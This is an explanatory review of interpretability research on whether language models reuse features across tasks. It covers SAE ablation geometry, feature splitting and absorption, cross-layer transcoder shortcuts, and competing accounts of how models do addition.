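Another approach is to remove the same feature in many contexts and compare the changes in the model's output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They studied Gemma-2-2B with SAEs of the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. They compared ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK SAEs, which differ mainly in how training keeps the number of active features low.

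For each prompt on which a feature is active, they run the rest of the model twice. One run starts from the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream, and the other from the same reconstruction without the feature. The effect on prompt c is the difference between the resulting logits:

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Both runs use the reconstruction, so replacing the model's original activity with an approximation doesn't confound the comparison. Removing the feature always changes the stream at layer 12 in the same direction, and only the size of the change varies. If Δ(c) points in different directions on different prompts, the later layers must have caused the difference.

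Hoang and colleagues expected the effects to depend on the kind of feature, and they borrow two terms from programming to describe this. A value-like feature stands for fairly fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever content the prompt supplies. They looked for these features with five tasks:

- In Literal Sequence Copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
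- In Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words. The model has to find the triggers among other words and give the right label.
- PrOntoQA uses invented categories. After examples showing that every storpist is a stopin, the model has to complete the rule "Every storpist is a".
- Token Translation gives several word pairs, such as "chair" and "Stuhl", and asks for the translation of another word.
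- RAVEL asks for facts about cities, such as the country that Paris is in.

Copying, labelling and rule completion depend on what the prompt supplies, so they serve as the pointer-like tasks. RAVEL depends on knowledge from training, so it serves as the value-like task. Translation depends on both, because the examples in the prompt specify the task but the German word for "apple" has to come from training.

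### How the two groups were selected

For each of the four tasks with examples in the prompt, Hoang and colleagues made 50,000 prompts that the model answers correctly, grouped into 1,000 families of 50. They kept a feature only if it was active at the last token on at least 90 percent of all prompts, and on at least 90 percent of the prompts in at least 90 percent of the families. This left 4 to 78 features per task, depending on the SAE.

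They selected the value-like features differently, by training a mask on RAVEL to find features that can change one fact about a city without changing others. Transferring these features from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing, for example, the language it associates with Paris. The mask selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, 2,828 from the TopK SAE and 3,654 from the Matryoshka SAE.

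Hoang and colleagues tested whether the pointer-like features matter by removing each task's whole set of them at the last token. Accuracy before the removal was 100 percent because they had kept only prompts the model answers correctly.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 features, 95.7% | 5 features, 65.1% | 4 features, 64.3% |
| Labelling | 25 features, 76.5% | 9 features, 18.4% | 14 features, 19.9% |
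| Rule completion | 78 features, 71.3% | 22 features, 47.1% | 20 features, 17.9% |
| Translation | 27 features, 89.9% | 14 features, 72.9% | 16 features, 66.0% |

*Number of features removed, and accuracy afterwards.*

Hoang and colleagues removed the same number of other features, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, and average accuracy stayed between 92 and 99 percent. The selected sets therefore matter to their tasks, especially in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The match can't be perfect, because most features that are active that often are already in the selected set.

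### Overlap between the tasks

Some of these features recur across tasks. In the TopK SAE, the sets for copying and labelling contain five and nine features and share four. Their Jaccard index of 0.40 is the highest that Hoang and colleagues report. In the Matryoshka SAE, labelling shares eight features with translation (an index of 0.36) and eight with rule completion (0.31).

The highest index for the ReLU SAE is 0.13, between labelling and rule completion. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the ReLU SAE has less reuse across tasks. But the labelling set has 25 features and the rule completion set has 78, so an index of 0.13 means they share about 12, nearly half of the labelling features. The index is low largely because one set is three times the size of the other. Even if all 25 labelling features were shared, it would only be 0.32.

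It's less clear what the shared features do. The selection rule tends to select any feature that is active at the end of nearly every prompt, including one that is active on most text. Such a feature would appear in several sets even if it had nothing to do with copying or following rules. The ablations removed whole sets, so they make it unlikely that the sets contain only irrelevant features, but they don't isolate the effect of the shared ones. Removing only the four features shared by copying and labelling, then testing the model on both tasks, would show whether those features are important.

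None of the features from the four tasks with examples appears in the RAVEL set for the same SAE. If the 78 ReLU features for rule completion had been drawn at random from the dictionary, about 15 would have been in the RAVEL set, so small numbers don't explain the lack of overlap. But the two sets were selected by different rules. A feature that is active on nearly every prompt can hardly carry information that distinguishes Paris from Tokyo, so the rules alone would keep the sets largely apart. Hoang and colleagues say the result does not mean that the whole dictionary divides into pointer-like and value-like features.

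### Consistent, structured and diffuse effects

To compare a feature's effects across prompts, Hoang and colleagues rescale every Δ(c) to length 1, so that only its direction matters. They then average the dot product over all pairs of different prompts:

C = average of v(i) · v(k), for i ≠ k

Here v(i) is the rescaled effect on prompt i. If removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction, C is 1. Hoang and colleagues count a feature as consistent if C is at least 0.8.

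If a feature isn't consistent, they look for a weaker pattern. The effects may lie along one line but point in opposite directions on different prompts, form a few clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions. If they find none of these and the effects spread over many dimensions, they classify the feature as diffuse. If the evidence fits none of the categories, they leave its geometry undefined. They use up to 64 prompts for each feature and exclude features with fewer than eight usable effects.

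| | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Consistent direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Some other structure | 1.3% | 14.1% | 37.3% | 30.5% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

(The 239 pointer-like cases include some features more than once, because a feature that recurs in several tasks counts separately for each.)

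Almost no feature in either group has a consistent effect on the output. This is the study's best-supported result, and it matters for steering, which means changing a feature's activity to control what a model writes. A feature can have a clear meaning and affect the answer without pushing the output in the same direction each time.

The contrast between the groups is less secure. Hoang and colleagues report that value-like features have structured effects more often, and the table shows the same pattern. But pointer-like features are active on nearly every prompt and should usually have close to the full 64 effects, while a value-like feature can qualify with eight. The test accepts structures of up to eight dimensions, and eight effects always fit within eight dimensions. A feature with exactly eight unrelated effects would therefore count as structured, whereas the same feature with 64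 would probably count as diffuse. Hoang and colleagues treat results based on fewer than 32 prompts as exploratory but include them in the totals. Repeating the comparison with the same number of prompts for every feature would show how much of the difference remains.

The large undefined group includes two-thirds of the pointer-like cases. Of the 80 that received a category, 74 were diffuse. Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to the undefined cases. They tested only one layer of one model, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

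### Different outputs from the same operation

A feature's effect on the output may vary because the feature performs the same operation on different content, as Hoang and colleagues suggest for the pointer-like group. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. These results therefore don't establish that most features have no fixed role.

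Removing an idealised copying feature would lower the logit of the word to be copied by 1 and change nothing else. Across 64 prompts with 64 different words, the dot product of any two effects would be zero, so C would be zero and the effects would span 64 dimensions. The effects would be diffuse by FEGA's measure, although the feature does the same thing every time.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they switched on the same group of synonym features in three languages. The model answered "little" in English, "minuscule" in French and a word for "tiny" in Chinese. The features performed the same operation each time, though they raised the probability of different tokens.

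A consistent effect on the output doesn't guarantee a consistent role either. A feature that always raises the score of "9" would provide the answer after "4 + 5 =", but after "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" it would promote a wrong answer that the rest of the model has to outweigh.

Variation in the logits therefore counts against the idea of a feature as a fixed control on the output, but it leaves open whether the role is the same. To decide between a changing role and changing content, a researcher would have to vary the two separately. The four features that the copying and labelling tasks share in the TopK SAE would be a good place to start. Prompts for both tasks could have the same set of answer words, and the researcher could then compare the effects of removing one feature:

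| Prompts compared | One operation on different content | A role that depends on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same answer | Similar effects | Similar effects |
| Different tasks, same answer | Similar effects | Different effects |
| Same task, different answers | Different effects | Could be either |

The informative comparison is between tasks with the same answer, but it needs a control, because removing anything a task depends on tends to lower the score of the correct word. If removing unrelated but equally important features has effects that are just as similar across tasks, the similarity is weak evidence of a shared operation.

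Measuring a feature's effects before they reach the output would also help. Hoang and colleagues propose applying their analysis at successive layers to find where a feature's effect spreads out. For a copying feature, one could check whether removing it first weakens the same later features or attention heads on every prompt, with the effects diverging only when those heads copy different words. That would be evidence that the feature has one role. If removing it affects different later features or heads from the start, its role probably changes with the context.

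The most direct test is to activate the feature where the model wouldn't otherwise use it. In a prompt that allows either copying or translation, activating a copying feature should make the model copy, and changing the word in the prompt should change the copied word. A feature that merely promotes certain words would promote the same ones whatever the prompt contained.

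## How the method can hide or invent reuse

All the tests so far have taken the dictionary's features as given. But a dictionary is a trained approximation of the model, and researchers group and name its features by judgement, so some of the similarities and differences they find between prompts come from the method. Some faults hide reuse by making two prompts look less alike than they are inside the model, and others can invent it by making them look more alike.

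### Feature splitting and absorption

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. This effect, called feature splitting, makes prompts with the same next word seem to have little in common.

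Requiring a feature to be active on all twelve prompts is a strict test. A feature active in 90 percent of the contexts that call for "during" would have only about a 28 percent chance of being active on all of twelve randomly chosen ones. The result is therefore good evidence against a perfectly general feature but weaker evidence against a fairly general one. The twelve prompts must also share something that the dictionary has no single feature for, since the model has to raise the same logit at the end of each.

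Feature absorption causes a general feature to stay inactive in some cases it should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Every active feature adds to the sparsity penalty. If New York has its own feature, training can reduce the penalty by making that feature also represent that New York is a U.S. city and leaving the general feature inactive.

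If a general U.S. city feature is active for Dallas but not for New York, prompts about the two would share no city feature, even if the model represents both as U.S. cities in the same way. Inhibiting the general feature could also mislead, because it would change the answer about Dallas but not the one about New York, as if the model used a different mechanism for New York.

A smaller dictionary has less room to split features, but captures less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, may keep general features alongside narrow ones.

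### Is observed reuse a lower bound?

Splitting can distort an overlap figure enough to take it from 1 to 0, even though the model is unchanged. Suppose a small dictionary has ten features active on one prompt and the same ten active on another, so the Jaccard index is 10/10, or 1. A larger dictionary splits each feature into one for questions and one for statements. If the first prompt is a question and the second is a statement, each has ten active features and they share none, so the index is 0/20, or 0. If only five of the ten had split, the index would be 5/15, or 0.33.

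Splitting can separate features that belong together, but it can't make two prompts share a feature they didn't share before. This is a reason to treat observed generalisation as a lower bound on the real amount.

The lower-bound argument is sound if feature splitting is the only source of error, but polysemantic features and features active on almost any text push the overlap figure up. The narrow features may also be correct. If the model has separate mechanisms for "during" in a history book and "during" in a patent, a low figure is accurate. The argument is a good reason not to conclude from low overlap that a model lacks a general mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism exists.

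On a prompt where one narrow "during" feature is active, a researcher could inhibit it and activate another narrow "during" feature at a comparable strength. If later features and the output stayed the same, the two would probably be pieces of one general feature. The severity of splitting also varies. In Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs four times as large barely changed the measured reuse within a task.

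### Reuse inside attention

Attribution graphs can miss a shared algorithm almost completely if attention heads carry it out, because the graphs freeze attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". In this behaviour, called induction, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it.

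The Aunt Sally graph shows "Sally" features raising the score of "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. That missing part of the procedure would also work for a repeated file name or chess move. Graphs for those texts would contain features for files or chess, so a researcher comparing them with the Aunt Sally graph would find little in common. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier methods based on attention heads could explain this case, so their own method may be worse here.

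Kamath and colleagues restored much of the missing information. As on the French antonym prompt, they split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

contribution = a(q) × a(k) × (v(q) · W v(k))

Here q is a feature at the attending position, k is a feature at the position it attends to, a is a feature's activation, v is its decoder vector, and W is a fixed matrix specific to the head. The score is the sum of the contributions, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

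In the Aunt Sally text, some attention heads link the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. Other heads then carry "Sally" to the end of the text, attending to it both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle features that these later heads use at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

A frozen graph can also show apparent reuse while hiding a difference in how the model reaches its answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" feed the step that decides the answer, and these features don't clearly explain why the answers differ. But different attention heads carry the signal. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to the banana if the two match, and "discordance heads" do so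 if they don't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 is changed to a 6, and the concordance heads attend more strongly to the second number in the correct version. Features for numbers separated by five interact with the 5 or the 6, and Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model works out the sum first. The banana and sum prompts therefore appear to share a checking step despite their unrelated subjects. However, the evidence for the sum comes from attention patterns and score contributions, without an intervention like the one on the banana prompt.

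The new method has its own limitations. A head divides its attention among all positions, so a high score matters only if it is higher than the others, and researchers still have to look by hand for whatever lowered the other scores. Kamath and colleagues also used SAEs of the residual stream instead of transcoders. As a result, the links through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold for only one prompt, which makes them less useful for studying reuse.

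### Groups, labels and selected examples

Researchers can invent reuse when they group features into supernodes by hand and give different features the same name. Interventions don't fully rule this out, because researchers usually change a whole supernode at once. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several ranges of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. A successful intervention therefore shows that something in the group matters at some depth, but only one or two of the features could be responsible.

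Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't regroup features afterward to avoid an inconvenient result. This doesn't establish that every feature belongs where they put it, but if the groups had no basis in the model, swapping Texas for California would have been unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

Labels based on examples can make a feature look more general than it is. When Ameisen and colleagues mistook a 6-and-9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, the wrong label implied that the model would also use it for 1+4 and 7+8. They also had trouble telling apart rough features of different scales, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the text they had looked at. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody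 can run every possible input as they did with two-digit sums.

Two prompts can share a feature even if its label is wrong, so labeling mistakes affect conclusions about what the model reuses more than conclusions about whether it reuses anything. Polysemantic features are a bigger problem because the same feature may represent unrelated things on different prompts. Researchers can address this only by testing the feature's role on each prompt.

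Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes and call them a biased sample. If graphs are easiest to read when a few general features account for most of the output, published examples will overrepresent reuse.

Lindsey and colleagues answer that the cases are existence proofs, and one well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, though not how common it is. Their experiment on rhyming poems is more useful for judging how common it is. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku activates features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it writes the second line. Lindsey and colleagues activated these features, and a "green" feature from another poem, in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding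 word in 70 percent of cases.

The random sample gives a success rate, which a hand-picked example can't. But the researchers forced the features to be active, so the rate measures how widely the features can work. Without this intervention, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or the dictionary lacks features for some of its plans.

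### Replacing judgement with rules

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by fixed rules. For each graph, a language model writes short probe prompts, usually four or five, that resemble the original prompt but vary its content. A program then records where each feature is most active on these prompts. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins a "Texas" group, and one that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before "capital" joins a "say capital" group.

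They tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT. The prompts asked for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painter. In each trial, they inhibited the groups for one answer and activated the groups for another. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of random features from the same layers but outside the relevant groups.

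| Prompts | New answer appears: groups | New answer appears: random | Old answer disappears: groups | Old answer disappears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 31.4% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 6.7% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 23.5% | 0.5% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

*Results with every group included and the default strength.*

The last column matters for every inhibition experiment in this field. Intervening on random features removed the old answer most of the time, and did so more often than intervening on the labelled groups on every kind of prompt except capitals. A strong intervention on a large set of features can break the answer. Getting the model to produce a particular new answer is much harder, and the labelled groups did better at this than random features on all four kinds of prompt.

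Birardi and Paulo report far higher success rates, such as 72.8 percent for capitals, after choosing the best combination of groups and the best strength for each swap. The random features also got several attempts, yet their success rate for capitals fell from 4.6 to 0.7 percent. The best of several attempts can't succeed less often than the average attempt if the scoring is the same, so something in the comparison is wrong. The results with default settings are a safer basis for judging the method.

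The study also offers some support for manual grouping. A researcher had already published hand-made supernodes for the Dallas prompt, with only 22 features. Birardi and Paulo used them to try to redirect prompts about 49 other states to Austin. The hand-made groups succeeded for 38 states, but for none when the labels were shuffled. The automatic groups, which could draw on 458 features, succeeded for 40.

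To check stability, Birardi and Paulo wrote five versions of the prompt for each of 97 cities, characters, products and paintings. Individual features peaked on the same token across wordings 85 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the subject. The paper reports mean Jaccard indices of 0.29 to 0.47 as the overlap between phrasings. But the figure for U.S. states comes from 1,225 pairs, the number of ways to pair 50 cities, so these indices seem to compare different cities rather than different wordings of one question.

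Birardi and Paulo also checked whether features shared by two graphs were put in the same group. For U.S. states, 77 percent of shared features were, 16 percent were put in the matching group for the other answer, and 7 percent were put in an unrelated group. For books, 40 percent were put in an unrelated group, which they attribute mainly to trouble matching literary names.

This is a rare estimate of how often shared features keep their role, but it relies on naming rules rather than interventions. Those rules can hide reuse by giving one feature different names in different graphs. For example, the same fifteen features are grouped under "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph, but they may be general features for naming a capital.

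### Errors that grow with distance

A graph can also leave out shared steps because the dictionary never captured them. In a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the answer is "telephone", cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features carry 61 percent of the influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 37 percent when per-layer transcoders are used instead. In both cases, the rest involves error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

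Unusual text makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't use the graph to trace what had activated the refusal features, or to tell whether the model had recognised the request by the same route it uses for a plainly worded one.

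The features that a graph does include may not interact as they do in the model. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the 18-layer research model and in its local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. With larger dictionaries, the direction of the effects was slightly less accurate and their size much less accurate.

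It is therefore safer to claim that two prompts share one link between neighbouring steps than that they share a long chain. Still, the graphs predict fairly well which features matter. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Many case studies also need only the order and direction of effects, not their exact size.

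### When several steps become one

A CLT can reproduce a model's activity perfectly and still misdescribe how the model produced it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a possible example in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers, which the collapsed CLT graph can't show.

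A toy network with known weights makes the problem clearer. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and has to detect whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The output i is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d, which happens for four of the sixteen possible inputs.

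A CLT trained on this network reproduced it perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features detected each of the four successful inputs separately and wrote the final answer directly. A single threshold is enough to detect one input. For example, a − b + c − d equals 4 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and is at most 2 for all the others, so a threshold between 2 and 4 picks out that case. A per-layer transcoder, which can't write to later layers, kept the second step.

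The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A single feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 2. Skipping a step therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing it.

This fault mainly hides reuse. The toy network applies one general second step to all its successful inputs, but the CLT shows four unrelated cases. A researcher who trusted the CLT would conclude that the network had memorised a table.

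Something similar may happen in real models. An exploratory comparison used two dictionaries to trace how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, where the word "sell" follows a list of verbs. The graph with per-layer transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on an invented licence and on 11 of 20 unrelated lists, and inhibiting them changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling". The graph with cross-layer transcoders had no matching features, which suggested pure memorisation.

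Nobody knows the true circuit for this sentence, and per-layer transcoders can introduce steps that a model doesn't have. A table of cases also grows quickly with the number of possible inputs, so a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can't replace every general step with a table. Still, a claim that a model has memorised an answer, or that two prompts share no intermediate step, is worth checking with a second type of dictionary. The more direct check is to block the suspected link between layers in the original model and see whether it still gets the answer right.

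### Different seeds and random weights

Two dictionaries of the same type can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 features were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only around 30 percent of the features matched. A feature that two prompts share in one dictionary may therefore have no close counterpart in another, and a count of shared features from a single training run has an unknown margin of error.

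Two dictionaries could divide the same information differently and still give similar overlaps, so a finding about the model may hold even if the dictionaries' features differ. Researchers can test this by training several dictionaries and repeating the whole measurement with each, but few studies of reuse have done so.

Tests with random weights raise a more basic doubt. Birardi and Paulo note that Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs can get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the SAEs themselves at random values. These partly frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability, of finding features that predict a given property, and of editing the model's behaviour.

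A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. A successful edit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction can overlap with whatever the model really uses, especially when a researcher can choose among many thousands of directions. But these problems cast more doubt on whether the feature is a real unit than on whether the model reuses the information. If changing a feature makes the model add different numbers in two dissimilar texts, the model must represent something about addition in a way that works in both, even if another dictionary would divide it into different features.

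### What the earlier interventions rule out

The transfers between plain sums and questions about months in Llama-3.1-8B are least affected by these faults. They copy part of the residual stream without using a dictionary, so feature splitting, mistaken labels and errors in a replacement model can't explain them.

The antonym and synonym swaps in English, French and Chinese use a feature dictionary. Features from one English prompt worked in all three languages, which makes it very unlikely that the features merely happened to be active together, or that supernodes with the same name stood for three separate operations. However, the swaps required unusually strong interventions.

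In the *Polymer* citation, replacing the 6-and-9 feature with the 9-and-9 feature changed the original model's output from 1995 to 1998. The shared feature is therefore not irrelevant or purely spurious, and the change can't be an artefact of the replacement model. The swap is weaker evidence that the features are labelled correctly, because it would also have produced 1998 if they were "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 8" features. The operand plots distinguish these possibilities for plain sums but not for citations.

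Another citation could settle this. If a journal began in 1959 and published one volume a year, volume 37 would also date from 1995, but the final 5 would come from adding 7 and 8. The feature should be inactive there if it responds only to adding 6 and 9, and as active as it was for *Polymer* if it responds to any sum ending in 5.

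## Lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms: what a shared feature implies

Saying that a model has learned to add "in general" can mean that one procedure handles every pair of numbers, or that the model applies the same procedure in many kinds of text. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, so Haiku's use of its 6-and-9 feature to date a citation does not establish both.

### Two kinds of generality

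An algorithm for addition, such as column addition, is a finite set of steps that gives the right sum for any two numbers, including numbers nobody has added before. A heuristic is a rule that covers only some inputs or supplies only part of the answer. For example, two even numbers always have an even sum, but knowing this rules out only half of the possible answers. A lookup table stores the answer for each input it lists, so it works only for those inputs.

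A lookup table for pairs of last digits needs only 55 entries if order doesn't matter, with 10 for pairs of equal digits and 45 for pairs of different digits. A model with a separate table for each of ten contexts, such as sums, citations and timetables, would need 550 entries. A model that used one table everywhere would need only 55, but it would still be using a lookup table.

Sharing does help with some new cases. If 7 + 8 had appeared in training only in written sums, a shared table would let the model use that entry in citations too. But if 7 + 8 had never appeared in training, the other 54 entries would not help, while a model that counted up from 7 could still get the answer.

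| | Used in one context | Used in many contexts |
|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for each pair | A digit table for written sums only | One digit table for sums, citations and timetables |
| One procedure for every pair | Column addition that works only after "calc:" | Column addition wherever a text calls for it |

Lookup tables and algorithms can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an algorithm can contain a table. Someone who adds in columns recalls 6 + 9 from memory, then carries the 1 and repeats the step in the next column. Because the step repeats, a table of 55 single-digit sums is enough to add numbers of any length, while a complete table for numbers from 0 to 99 would need 5,050 entries. Finding a lookup feature therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm, and one has to look at what the model does with the result. In the graph for 36+59, Haiku combines the last digit with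 a rough estimate of the sum instead of carrying a 1, so it doesn't seem to be doing column addition.

### A bag of heuristics

The case against an algorithm comes mainly from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). They studied the four basic arithmetic operations in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components matter, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

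In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator in an arithmetic prompt to the final position, where the MLPs from about layer 16 on produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the circuit preserved 96 percent of the model's performance. Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high performance. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation.

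They then made operand plots for the most important neurons, sorted the patterns into types, and used a program to check which types each neuron matched. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other patterns depend on a remainder, on particular digits, or on whether the two numbers are equal. A neuron counted as a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most had an overlap of at least 0.6 with a pattern. Of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91 percent met this threshold.

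Nikankin and colleagues tested the role of these neurons with two ablations:

- They removed all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems.
- They took one problem at a time and removed neurons from all the patterns it fits. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons for patterns it doesn't fit.

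The researchers conclude that the model combines many simple heuristics, each adding a little support for the right answer, rather than following one robust algorithm or recalling whole sums. Training doesn't seem to begin with a different method either. In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000, removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero.

The 91 percent figure is weaker evidence against an algorithm than it looks. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 matches one of the patterns, but column addition would also need something like it. Calling the collection a "bag" also requires showing that the rules work more or less independently. The ablations partly support this, since accuracy often held up after one pattern was removed. Nikankin and colleagues allow for some order, because neurons that depend on a single number often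 pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

The argument's scope is also limited because all four models treat a number such as 226 as one token. Column addition requires separate digits, so a model that receives each digit as its own token might learn a different method.

### The clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They began with how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers. A number's representation has a part that grows steadily with its size and several parts that repeat, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these make a generalised helix:

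helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

The bracket holds nine numbers, and C is a matrix that maps them into the residual stream. Each period works like a clock face. On a face with ten hours, 36 and 59 sit at 6 and 9, or 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On a face with a hundred hours, the two angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position of 95. Adding angles works for any pair, so a model that adds this way has one procedure instead of a list of cases.

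To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran sums with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own activity. Using nine principal components instead of the helix raised it by 6.13, and using a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the result doesn't come merely from the formula's flexibility.

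At the final position, a helix for the sum also fits GPT-J's activity well. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to this position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores for possible answers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values from periodic formulas, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values.

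They also suggest why a model might need the clock faces. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and added positions along it. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time. A tiny error in position can turn 95 into 94 or 96, so a representation of size has to be combined with one that tracks the last digit.

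The gap in the argument is the rotation itself. The obvious way to do it is with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. Their evidence covers what goes into the step and what comes out. A table could connect the two just as well. An entry for 6 and 9 could write the position of 5 on the ten-hour face, and the activity before and after it would look the same. The helix for the sum also explains less of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour than GPT-J's, and they think it likely that Llama uses a modified method.

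### Where the accounts agree and differ

Ameisen and colleagues place their findings between these two. They found many of the same heuristics in Haiku, but connected in stages, from the two numbers through the lookup features to the sum. They call this a "Graph of Heuristics". They also describe their features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock method. But some important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't repeat at regular intervals and so don't fit on a clock face.

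All three accounts have the model combine partial information about the answer's size and its last digit, so GPT-J's errors are less useful for choosing between them. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. A clock with a reliable ten-hour face would produce these errors, but so would a reliable digit table with a poor estimate of size. Failed carrying doesn't explain them, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry.

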